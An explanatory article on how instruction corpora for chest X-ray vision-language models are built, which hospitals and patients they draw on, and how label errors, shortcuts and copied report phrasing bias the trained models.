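# Instruction corpora for medical vision-language models: how they are built and what biases they carry

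## What a medical instruction corpus is

A medical vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. When asked to describe a chest X-ray, it drafts the report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. When asked a question about the image, it names the abnormalities or gives the position of one. Most of the work in this field concerns chest X-rays, partly because they are common. Hospitals take more than 1.4 billion a year, according to *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024).

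Models learn these tasks from an instruction corpus, a training set of images paired with requests and the answers the model should give. Each example, called an instruction pair, contains one image with either a single request and answer or a whole conversation. Builders usually make these pairs by converting source datasets, which are published collections of images that already come with reports, labels or boxes. The labels often come from a report labeller, software that reads a radiology report and marks each finding on a set list as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Where the source datasets lack a suitable question or answer, a language model often writes one. An answer in the corpus can therefore be several steps removed from the judgment of anyone who looked at the image.

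### The model and what training rewards

A vision-language model has three parts. The image encoder turns the X-ray into lists of numbers, roughly one list for each small patch of the picture. The adapter, a much smaller network, converts those lists into the form in which the language model handles words. The language model then takes the converted image together with the request and writes the answer. Chen, Varma and colleagues (2024), in *CheXagent*, put this into one line:

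$$y = M_l(M_b(M_v(x_I)), x_T)$$

The encoder $M_v$ processes the image $x_I$, the adapter $M_b$ converts the encoder's output, and the language model $M_l$ combines the converted output with the request text $x_T$ to produce the response $y$.

Builders usually fine-tune an existing model, which means they take one already trained on general images and text and continue its training on the medical corpus. Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues (2025) built the chest X-ray model *RadVLM* by adjusting all three parts of an existing model at once, in a single pass through the corpus that took 128 processors about 12 hours. Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) used less computing power for *LLaVA-Med*. They first trained only the adapter, then the adapter and the language model together, and left the encoder unchanged throughout. When the encoder is left unchanged, the corpus can change how the model describes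 an image but not what the encoder picks up from it.

Fine-tuning works by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Deperrois and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as

$$p(x_a \mid x_v, x_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_v, x_{q,<i}, x_{a,<i})$$

$x_v$ stands for the image after conversion, $x_q$ for the question, and $x_a$ for the stored answer, which is $L$ tokens long. $x_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token, and "$<i$" means everything before it. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the stored answer, each given the image, the question and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to make this product as large as possible across the corpus. In practice, the computer minimises the negative logarithm of the product, called the loss. If the stored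 answer is the single token "Yes", the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.9 and about 2.30 when it gives it a probability of 0.1.

Training rewards the model for reproducing the answer in the corpus, whether or not that answer is correct for the image. The image appears in the formula only as a condition, to the right of the bar. Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung and the stored answer to "Is there a collapsed lung?" is "No". Training on that pair makes the model more likely to answer "No" for this image and similar ones.

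Another weakness of the objective, as Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-X*, is that the loss does not depend on clinical importance. It penalizes a swap of "Yes" and "No" no more than a harmless change of wording, and treats the omission of a life-threatening finding the same as the omission of a trivial one. To address this, they add a second training stage that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and a scoring rule determines which of them to make more likely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, add a similar stage to their model CheXOne. This does change how much different errors count. But the scoring rules in CARE-X compare the model's report with the reference report and its yes-or-no answer with the stored one, so they still reward the model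 for matching a reference that is wrong.

### What one pair looks like

The public release of RadVLM's corpus is a text file of records in a common format called JSON. Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues (2025), in *RadVLM Instruction Dataset*, give every record two fields, "image" and "conversations". With one of RadVLM's classification examples filled in, a record looks like this:

| Field | Content |
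|---|---|
| image | path/to/image.jpg |
| conversations, entry 1, from | human |
| conversations, entry 1, value | a placeholder for the image, then "Are there identifiable abnormalities on this Chest X-ray?" |
| conversations, entry 2, from | gpt |
| conversations, entry 2, value | "Yes, there is one abnormality identified: pneumothorax." |

(Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, the usual cause of a collapsed lung.) The name "gpt" comes from LLaVA, the general-purpose model whose file format the builders adopted. It marks the model's side of the exchange, regardless of who or what wrote the text. The record has no field for the writer of the answer, the hospital, or the patient's age and sex, and only the file path identifies the source dataset. The older *RaDialog Instruct Dataset* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2024) has an equally spare layout, with an instruction,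 an output and an image identifier.

The other kinds of task have the same format. In report generation, the request is "Draft a concise report for this image", and the answer is a paragraph of findings: a small right pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), a heart of normal size and an artificial joint in the right shoulder. In grounding, the model locates a body part, a finding or a phrase in the image. In one example, the request is for the left apical zone (the top of the left lung), and the answer contains the box [0.57, 0.14, 0.85, 0.3]. These numbers are the top-left and bottom-right corners as fractions of the image's width and height. The model predicts them as tokens, just as it does words. The box is on the right of the image because a chest X-ray conventionally shows the patient as if facing the viewer.

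A conversation contains several requests in sequence. In one RadVLM conversation, the first question is what the X-ray shows, and the answer mentions an enlarged heart outline and a suspected partial collapse at the base of the left lung. The second is where the enlargement is, and the answer gives a box marking the location. Later questions are about fluid and the meaning of "atelectasis", the medical word for that collapse. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, wrote both the questions and the answers.

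Zhang and colleagues recently added a paragraph of reasoning between the question and the answer. A language model writes it from the question, the stored answer and the radiologist's report. Their published example refers to "directly observed abnormalities" and calls the heart "unchanged", although nobody could tell that from a single image. The training objective rewards the vision-language model for reproducing that word as it does for any other.

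### The main corpora

The first large corpora were broad. Li and colleagues took figures and captions from articles in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers, and had GPT-4 write conversations from the text alone. In the same year, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gathered 16 million scans of many body parts for *Towards Generalist Foundation Model for Radiology by Leveraging Web-scale 2D&3D Medical Data* (2023) and filtered them down to a radiology set, RadMD. They dropped the two largest collections of journal figures because academic prose and 2D journal images differ from what hospitals produce.

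Later corpora mostly cover only chest X-rays and draw on hospital reports. *RaDialog* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2025) first appeared online in 2023 and was later published in conference proceedings (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026). The first version of CheXinstruct, released in January 2024, had the often-quoted 28 public datasets. By that December, Chen and colleagues counted 32 datasets and 8.5 million samples. A successor with added reasoning text, used to train CheXOne, is the largest corpus in the table.

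| Corpus and builders | Date | Size | Sources | Tasks | Who or what wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, Li and colleagues | 2023 | 600,000 caption pairs; 60,000 images with conversations | Journal figures; five image types in the conversations | Description, conversation | Article authors; GPT-4 |
| RadMD, Wu and colleagues | 2023 | 3 million | Public datasets, case reports, teaching websites; 2D and 3D scans | Diagnosis, questions, reports, scan type | Clinicians and article authors; ChatGPT for about a million pairs |
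| RaDialog, Pellegrini and colleagues | 2023 | About 580,000 | Mainly MIMIC-CXR | Ten, including report correction | Radiologists; report labeller; the open model Vicuna |
| CheXinstruct, Chen and colleagues | January 2024 | 6.1 million | 28 public datasets | 34 | Researchers wrote ten request templates per task; answers from the source datasets |
| RadVLM, Deperrois and colleagues | 2025 | About 1 million | Public chest X-ray datasets | Reports, classification, grounding, conversation | Radiologists, with GPT-4o-mini as editor; report labeller; GPT-4o-mini for conversations |
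| CheXinstruct-v2 and CheXReason, Zhang and colleagues | April 2026 | 14.7 million, of which 4.5 million with reasoning | 30 public datasets | 36 | As CheXinstruct; a language model for the reasoning |
| CARE-X, Ranjit and colleagues | August 2026 | About 5 million | Public chest X-ray datasets | Reports, questions, grounding, tubes and lines | Radiologists; existing labels and questions; GPT-5.1 for device labels |

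A corpus's size is the number of pairs it contains, not the number of patients. In the first CheXinstruct, 1.1 million distinct training images appear 9.3 million times, an average of 8.6 times each, so a mistake in one report can turn up in several pairs. RadVLM has 1,022,742 pairs according to its paper and 1,115,021 according to the abstract of the release. The downloadable file holds only 719,675, because the terms of some source datasets did not allow the builders to redistribute the material, and this total counts pairs from the smaller sources up to four times.

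Not every builder aimed at medical accuracy throughout. Pellegrini and colleagues say they do not claim that their generated answers are completely correct. Those answers serve mainly to keep the language model from losing its general conversational ability while it learns to write reports. *CheXthought* (2026), by contrast, contains 103,592 written reasoning traces for which 501 radiologists in 71 countries read the images themselves. It covers 50,312 X-rays, a small fraction of what conversion yields.

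### Measures of a trained model

To test a model on a finding, researchers compare its answers with reference answers and count four outcomes. Ranjit and colleagues did this on 1,047 X-rays from Narayana Health, a hospital network in India. One question was whether any tube, line or other device was visible; 869 images had one and 178 did not. The counts below are calculated from their published rates and may be off by a few because of rounding.

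| | CheXOne | CARE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Device present, model answers yes | 869 | 773 |
| Device present, model answers no | 0 | 96 |
| No device, model answers yes | 178 | 25 |
| No device, model answers no | 0 | 153 |

Sensitivity, the share of images with the finding that the model labels positive, was 1.00 (869 of 869) for CheXOne and 0.89 (773 of 869) for CARE-X. The false positive rate, the share of images without the finding that the model labels positive, was 1.00 for CheXOne and 0.14 for CARE-X. (Many papers instead give specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.) CheXOne answered yes for practically every image. The comparison comes from CARE-X's builders, but a false positive rate of 1.00 is hard to interpret any other way.

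F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the model's positive calls that are right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

On these counts, F1 is 0.91 for CheXOne and 0.93 for CARE-X. The two models look nearly equal because F1 ignores correct negative answers and most of these patients had a device. The same tendency to answer yes would give a very low F1 for a rare finding. Only 27 of the 1,047 images showed pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen), so a model that always answered yes would get an F1 of 0.05. Because F1 depends on how common a finding is, it is a poor way to compare patient groups with different rates of disease.

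AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Calculating it requires a score for each image, not just a yes or no. Suppose two images with a finding score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The model ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Turning scores into answers also requires a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. With a threshold of 0.5, the model finds one of the two cases and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 lets it find both cases with no additional false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a model with a good AUROC can still miss many cases, and two groups of patients can have the same AUROC but quite different sensitivities at a shared threshold. A model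 that only writes text has no such threshold to adjust, which is why Ranjit and colleagues attached separate classifiers to theirs.

### Three meanings of bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for three things. One is label errors that lean in a particular direction. For example, when the report labeller marks a finding as uncertain, Deperrois and colleagues record it as absent. Any resulting errors make patients look healthier than they are, and a larger corpus built the same way will not average them out.

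Bias can also mean that the corpus does not represent the patients or hospitals for which the model will be used. This can happen even when every label is correct. Ranjit and colleagues criticize existing models for this problem, describing them as trained predominantly on Western data.

Unequal performance between groups is a property of the trained model, and researchers find it by testing. Chen and colleagues, for instance, tested CheXagent across sex, race and age groups and reported disparities. Researchers usually summarize such disparities as the fairness gap, the difference in a chosen measure between the best-served and worst-served groups.

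Wrong labels and unrepresentative patients can both cause unequal performance, but they don't always. Errors spread evenly over all patients may lower sensitivity equally for everyone, and a group with plenty of images in the corpus can still get worse results if its reports were less accurate. Wrong labels can also hide unequal performance if the test set takes its reference answers from the same kind of reports. If radiologists overlooked a disease more often in one group, a model that also misses it is scored as correct.

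## Choosing the hospitals and patients

Few hospitals have published 100,000 or more chest X-rays, and fewer have also published the radiologists' reports, so builders of instruction corpora often reuse the same source datasets. The five most important are MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston; CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital in California; ChestX-ray14, from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland; PadChest, from the San Juan hospital in Alicante, Spain; and VinDr-CXR, from two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam.

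### The patients in the five datasets

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts the images by sex, age and race. The percentages below are shares of images, calculated from those counts.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 357,167 | 223,458 | 112,120 | 160,736 | 5,323 |
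| Patients | 61,927 | 64,925 | 30,805 | 67,590 | 5,323 |
| Female | 48% | 41% | 44% | 50% | 42% |
| Male | 52% | 59% | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Age under 18 | 0% | under 0.1% | 5% | 3% | 24% (doubtful) |
| Age 18–40 | 14% | 14% | 28% | 9% | 16% |
| Age 40–60 | 31% | 31% | 44% | 26% | 26% |
| Age 60–80 | 40% | 39% | 23% | 39% | 28% |
| Age over 80 | 15% | 16% | 1% | 23% | 5% |
| White | 61% | 56% | no record | no record | no record |
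| Black | 16% | 5% | no record | no record | no record |
| Asian | 3% | 10% | no record | no record | no record |
| Other race | 20% | 28% | no record | no record | no record |

Patients who needed many X-rays contribute more images, so a group's share of the images can differ from its share of the patients. This effect is larger in MIMIC-CXR, collected in Boston, which averages 5.8 images per patient, than in PadChest, which averages 2.4.

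ChestX-ray14, PadChest and VinDr-CXR do not record patients' race, so the only data on race come from two American hospitals. The one in Boston supplied 82% of the images from patients recorded as Black. A model trained on data from both hospitals therefore has little basis for distinguishing features typical of Black patients from those typical of the Boston hospital.

The age figures for VinDr-CXR need particular caution. Yang and colleagues used only 5,323 of its 18,000 images and counted 1,298 patients under 18, but most of these are probably adults whose age was recorded as zero. According to *Prevention is better than cure* (2023), 68% of the records lack an age, and many others give it as zero. The same paper found only 107 training images of children aged 1 to 17, which the dataset's makers had left in by accident. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) also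 mentions a VinDr-CXR patient with a recorded age of 238.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports wrong ages in ChestX-ray14. It also reports duplicate images, conflicting records of patients' sex and a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in PadChest.

The images are also old. MIMIC-CXR covers 2011 to 2016, CheXpert 2002 to 2017, PadChest 2009 to 2017 and ChestX-ray14 1992 to 2015, so none of the four contains images from the COVID-19 pandemic or later.

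The choice of hospitals is even narrower for report writing. The NIH has not released its reports, PadChest's are in Spanish, and VinDr-CXR provides radiologists' boxes and labels instead of reports. Stanford's reports became available only with *CheXpert Plus* (2024), which describes itself as only the second large English release of X-rays with reports. Until then, MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, was practically the only one. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a review, surveyed 14 report-writing models and found that 11 had trained only on chest X-rays, mainly from MIMIC-CXR.

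### One hospital under several names

A long list of source datasets can make a corpus look more varied than it is. Chest ImaGenome and MS-CXR both use MIMIC-CXR images, the first adding boxes around 29 body regions and the second adding boxes for phrases from reports. CheXpert Plus adds reports to CheXpert, and PadChest-GR adds boxes and sentences to PadChest images. Deperrois and colleagues list seven datasets for the full RadVLM corpus, but the images come from four places.

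Their composition table gives the number of pairs from each source and how often each pair occurs in training. Counting the repetitions, Boston's contribution is

$$232{,}344 + 237{,}912 + 80{,}000 + 80{,}312 + (3 \times 971) + (4 \times 858) = 636{,}913$$

The first two numbers are the report-writing and classification pairs from MIMIC-CXR. Then come the body regions from Chest ImaGenome, the conversations about MIMIC-CXR images, and the two sets from MS-CXR, which training repeats three and four times. The same sum for the other places gives:

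| Place | Dataset names | Tasks | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | MIMIC-CXR, Chest ImaGenome, MS-CXR | Reports, classification, boxes for body regions and phrases, conversations | 636,913 | 57.8% |
| Stanford | CheXpert, CheXpert Plus | Reports, classification | 369,395 | 33.5% |
| Hanoi | VinDr-CXR | Boxes for abnormalities | 78,267 | 7.1% |
| Alicante | PadChest-GR | Boxes for phrases, conversations | 17,856 | 1.6% |

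Two American hospitals, in Boston and Stanford, supply 91% of the examples when repetitions are counted. Without repetitions, Boston has 61%, Stanford has 36%, and Hanoi's share drops to 3%. The rows add up to 1,102,431 examples with repetitions and 1,039,584 without. Deperrois and colleagues report a total of 1,022,742, which matches neither sum, but the discrepancy hardly affects the shares.

The task an image is used for also depends on which hospital it came from. All the reports used to train RadVLM come from Boston or Stanford, and the task of locating a named abnormality uses only images from Hanoi. The corpus therefore contains no examples of reports on Vietnamese X-rays, and the model may write them poorly.

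### How a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

Training rewards a model for using anything in the image that makes the stored answer more probable. A "shortcut" is a feature that accompanies a disease in the training data without being a sign of it. The hospital can be a shortcut, because a given disease is more common in some hospitals' datasets than in others.

A model can appear to detect a disease in pooled data when it only recognizes which hospital an image came from. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, prepared comparable subsets of four of the datasets. Pneumothorax accounted for 1,462 of 14,180 labels in the Stanford subset but only 48 of 20,817 in the subset of PadChest, from Alicante. Suppose that each label belongs to a separate image, the two subsets are pooled, and a model can only tell Stanford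 images from Alicante ones. If it gives every Stanford image a high score for pneumothorax and every Alicante image a low one, its AUROC on the pooled images is 0.79, counting ties as half. That would pass for a moderately good detector, but within either hospital its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

Similar clues exist inside a single hospital. One is the projection, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. Patients who can stand usually have a posteroanterior image, taken from back to front. Staff often X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which gives an anteroposterior image, taken from front to back. A model can raise its estimate of serious disease just by recognizing an anteroposterior image. Signs of age are another clue. In MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion appears in 17.2% of images from patients under 60 and 29.8% of those from older patients,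 according to *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026).

Treatment also shows up in the images. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, which is easier to see than the air around the lung. Pedersen and colleagues cite an older result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose pneumothorax classifier had an AUROC of 0.940 on ChestX-ray14 images with drains and 0.770 on those without. Detection is most useful in the cases without a drain, since nobody has treated them yet.

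Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same effect in MedCLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with text instead of writing answers. They trained small classifiers on the output of its unchanged image encoder. The gap was much smaller, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. But this is weak evidence that MedCLIP is safer. Software had supplied the drain labels for the images without pneumothorax, and three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain".

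In PadChest, the make of the scanner is another possible clue. In the training images that Pedersen and colleagues used, 219 of 34,439 from Philips machines showed pneumothorax, against 29 of 34,683 from the other manufacturer, so it was about eight times as common in the Philips images. The other manufacturer's images also have a letter "R" in the corner, so a model could tell the two makes apart without detecting subtle differences. It is unclear whether MedCLIP did this, because the test set contained only four images showing pneumothorax from that manufacturer.

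Torralba and Efros popularized a test they named "Name That Dataset!", which measures how easily a network can recognize where an image came from. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), Rafferty and Rajan ran it on four datasets: MIMIC-CXR (Boston), CheXpert (Stanford), ChestX-ray14 (the NIH) and PadChest (Alicante). They trained a standard DenseNet-161 network to name the source from the pixels alone. It recognized 90% of the CheXpert images and practically all of the others, whereas guessing would have got 25% right. The images therefore contain easily learned clues to their source, though the test does not prove that a network trained to find disease relies on them.

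Training a model to write reports further encourages it to recognize which hospital an image came from. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) points out that text, like images, can carry signals of its source dataset. In an instruction corpus, the stored answer for an image from a Boston hospital is a report from the same hospital, with its usual phrasing and order of findings. Recognizing the hospital helps the model predict those words and so lowers the loss, even when it doesn't help with the diagnosis.

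### Tests on other hospitals' images

The most direct way to measure the damage is to train a model at one hospital and test it at another. Rafferty and Rajan did this with seven image classifiers: ResNet50, ResNet101, ResNeXt101, DenseNet161, two sizes of ConvNeXt, and EfficientNetV2-S. All are convolutional networks that score each finding and write no text. The researchers trained each one separately on each of four datasets and tested every resulting model on all four. They kept only posteroanterior images, so that projection could not explain the differences, and put each patient in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

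They also had to make the labels comparable, and settled on six: no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax, enlarged heart, pleural effusion and lung cancer. The lung cancer label is a loose match, since it combines "lung lesion" in the Boston and Stanford data with "mass" and "nodule" in the other two datasets.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six labels and, by calculation from the published results, over the seven networks.

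| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The networks averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 on images from their own hospital, but many were close to chance on images from elsewhere. The area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to finding the positive cases, fell even further. For networks trained on PadChest, it dropped by more than 0.5 in Boston and at Stanford.

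Decision thresholds transferred worst of all. Rafferty and Rajan chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 at the training hospital and kept them for the others, as a hospital that buys a finished product might have to. With those thresholds, ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had an average sensitivity of 0.999 and a false positive rate of 0.999 in Boston. Since "no finding" is one of the six labels, the model labeled practically every patient as both healthy and ill.

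It is hard to know how much of this is due to the hospitals. When trained on images from Boston and tested on images from Alicante, ResNet101 scored 0.860, while ResNeXt101, a similar network, scored 0.485. Rafferty and Rajan used the same random seed throughout, so we can't tell from their results how much scores vary by chance. They conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the choice of network. The averages support this, but a difference between hospitals can't by itself explain why two similar networks score so differently on the same images.

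Results were much better in a comparison within Boston. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2024) took a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 259,361 X-rays from the city's Veterans Affairs (VA) outpatient service. Men made up 93% of the VA patients, compared with 52% in MIMIC-CXR, and 77% of the VA examinations were of people over 60, compared with 59%. Only 0.3% of the VA images were recorded as anteroposterior, compared with 39% in MIMIC-CXR, although most VA images had no recorded projection.

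| Finding | AUROC, MIMIC-CXR test images | AUROC, VA images |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.894 | 0.920 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.813 | 0.868 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.793 | 0.753 |
| Support devices | 0.876 | 0.793 |
| Fracture | 0.714 | 0.619 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.727 | 0.519 |
| Average of all 14 labels | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The cardiomediastinum is the heart and the tissue between the lungs. The average loss was small, and four labels improved. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that outpatients may be easier to X-ray well. If so, better images could be offsetting some of the loss from changing hospitals.

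Part of the loss came from the labels. The researchers kept the same classifier and images but replaced the CheXpert report labeller with its successor, CheXbert. The number of VA images marked positive for enlarged cardiomediastinum fell from 33,970 to 7,466, and the AUROC for that finding rose to 0.600. For an enlarged heart, the AUROC rose from 0.753 to 0.862, above the Boston figure. A cross-hospital test therefore measures differences in labelling as well as in patients and machines, and this probably applies to Rafferty and Rajan's results too.

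At the VA, the AUROC also fell between 2020 and 2022 for nearly every finding. Chandrashekar and colleagues mention the pandemic as a possible reason but did not test it.

### Report-writing models away from their training hospital

Instruction corpora mostly train models that generate text, and the clearest experiment on such models comes from a public leaderboard. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with the same architecture, one trained on Boston reports, one on Stanford reports and one on both. The test sets were 2,347 examinations from Boston, 200 from Stanford, 590 from the Indiana University collection IU X-ray, and 10,000 from 67 medical sites across the United States. The main score, RadCliQ, combines overlap in wording with agreement on findings. The table shows its reciprocal for the findings section of the report, so higher is better.

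| Trained on | Boston | Stanford | IU X-ray | 67 US sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Stanford | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.83 |

Scores can be compared fairly only within a column, because some collections are easier than others. Each model trained on a single hospital's data scored higher on that hospital's examinations than the model trained at the other hospital, although the Stanford difference is uncertain with only 200 examinations. Training on both hospitals' data gave the best score on every collection, which the researchers take as evidence that adding a second dataset improves generalization.

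The gain looks smaller on the other measures. SembScore runs a report labeller on the model's report and the radiologist's, then compares the 14 findings. At the 67 sites, the model trained on Boston data scored 0.44, the Stanford model 0.43 and the combined model 0.44. On GREEN, which uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors, the Boston model scored higher than the combined one, 0.52 to 0.49. Adding the second hospital seems to have helped mainly with the reports' wording.

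Other tests also suggest that wording suffers more than content. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025), three public models lost 3 to 15 points on measures of wording when testing moved to 1,300 examinations from eight US states. *CliQ-RRG* (2026) reports a moderate loss on wording and fairly stable clinical scores for a model tested at 79 sites that contributed no training data. But Sun, Jiang and Chen (2026) warn in *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* that a model in a new setting may produce valid-looking reports that repeat themselves and omit findings, and that a single score may not reveal this.

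The leaderboard also includes two models trained on instruction corpora from the previous section. RaDialog, which learned report writing from MIMIC-CXR alone, scored 0.88 at the 67 sites and came fifth of 16. An early CheXagent, trained on the 28 datasets of CheXinstruct, scored 0.67 and came fourteenth. The comparison shows that training on many datasets doesn't guarantee good reports at other sites. It isn't evidence that variety does harm, because the two models differ in much besides their data.

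### What more hospitals would fix, and who is missing

Adding hospitals exposes a model to more scanners, corner markers and report styles, which makes each one less useful as a clue to the diagnosis. This works only if every hospital contributes both healthy and sick patients, in proportions that are roughly similar across hospitals. A builder who takes most pneumothorax cases from one hospital and most normal images from another creates the same shortcut that gave the imaginary detector its AUROC of 0.79.

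Some problems would remain in a much larger collection. Drains accompany treated pneumothorax in every hospital, so adding hospitals would add more examples of the same association. If builders run one labeller over all the reports, its mistakes will recur throughout the collection. A threshold that suits the pooled data may be wrong for a particular clinic, which would have to check it on its own patients.

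More hospitals of the same kind would not bring in the patients who are missing now, such as children. MIMIC-CXR has no images of children and CheXpert has 103, and the hospitals that produced these two datasets supplied 91% of RadVLM's examples. ChestX-ray14 and PadChest each have more than 5,000 images of patients under 18, but these make up at most 5% of either dataset. Builders who want more images of children could start with VinDr-PCXR, a separate Vietnamese collection.

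Geographic bias is harder to correct. None of the five main datasets comes from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. In *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022) describe the public collections as mainly from high-income countries, with reports in English. Their own dataset has 40,967 images of 19,351 patients from a large hospital in São Paulo. They adapted the CheXpert labeller to extract labels from the Portuguese reports, but did not release the reports. A corpus builder can therefore use the dataset to teach a model to name findings, but not to write a report.

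## Turning radiology reports into report-writing examples

Radiologists write reports for doctors who know the patient, and often compare the new X-ray with older ones. An instruction corpus reuses these reports as the answers a model should give from one image alone. Builders therefore cut and edit the reports first, which affects which findings the model learns to mention.

### From hospital report to instruction pair

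An invented report describes a frontal and a lateral (side-on) X-ray of a 71-year-old woman. The indication (the reason for the scan) is "Heart failure, cough. Pneumonia?" The findings are "Heart size is unchanged since the prior study. The small left pleural effusion has increased. Trace of fluid on the right. No pneumothorax." The impression (the radiologist's summary) is "Growing left effusion. No pneumonia. Discussed with Dr. ___ by telephone." In this example, only the lateral image shows the fluid on the right.

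| Step | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only findings and impression | The answer no longer contains the patient's history | The diagnosis of heart failure and the doctor's question |
| Drop the lateral view, and any study without usable text | One frontal image for each answer | The only image that shows the fluid on the right |
| Remove comparisons | No claims about a scan the model cannot see | Everything about the heart, and the news that the effusion is growing |
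| Remove what no image can show | No invented telephone calls | Nothing in this case |
| Add the request "Draft a concise report for this image" | A finished instruction pair | Nothing more, but the request does not mention pneumonia |

The stored answer is now "Small left pleural effusion. Trace of fluid on the right. No pneumothorax. Left effusion. No pneumonia." A patient with heart failure may well have an enlarged heart, but the answer doesn't mention one. It also still mentions fluid that the frontal image doesn't show, which an editor working from the text alone can't notice.

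The mention of the telephone call matters because models copy such sentences. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) reports a test on emergency patients in which the model MedVersa added an invented statement about communication with a physician.

For RadVLM, Deperrois and colleagues started with 377,110 MIMIC-CXR images and kept 232,344 image-report pairs for training and 3,282 for testing. From 223,228 CheXpert Plus pairs, they kept 178,368. They don't break down the losses, but their classification pairs, which also use only frontal images, allow a rough estimate. MIMIC-CXR supplied 237,912 of these, so lateral views probably account for nearly all the images dropped from that dataset. CheXpert supplied 191,027, about 12,700 more than the report-writing pairs from the same hospital. Missing or unusable text may explain that difference.

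Finding the right sections of a report takes care. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, accepted text only under clear headings such as "FINDINGS:" or "IMPRESSION:". For LLaVA-Rad, another chest X-ray model, researchers instead had GPT-4 sort the free text of MIMIC-CXR into indication, findings and impression. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, reused the result, which covers 213,365 training studies, compared with 227,835 studies in all of MIMIC-CXR. A language model can place sentences that have no heading, but it may also put them in the wrong section or reword them.

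### Why models invent earlier scans

Radiology reports often compare the current image with earlier ones. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. The share of reports that make comparisons is lower, because the keyword "change" also occurs in phrases like "emphysematous change", which describes damaged lung tissue.

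Next-token training teaches a model to repeat these phrases. Suppose that 40% of the reports for a certain kind of image continue "Heart size is" with "unchanged". If the model's only input is the current image, it has no information about which of these patients had an earlier scan. Its loss is lowest when it gives "unchanged" a probability of 0.4 for all of them, including those who have never had an X-ray before.

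Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, measured the effect of the comparisons by training their model, RadTex, with and without them. When RadTex was trained on the original reports, 43.0% of the reports it generated referred to an earlier examination it had not been given. The researchers then deleted every training sentence containing "prior" or "compar" (as in "compared" and "comparison") and retrained the model. The invented references fell by 99.8%, to about one report in a thousand.

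This is good evidence that the training text causes the problem, but the 99.8% figure overstates the improvement. The same word filter was used to clean the reports and count the references, so both steps missed comparisons that used different wording. For example, the published sample from the model trained on cleaned reports still describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance".

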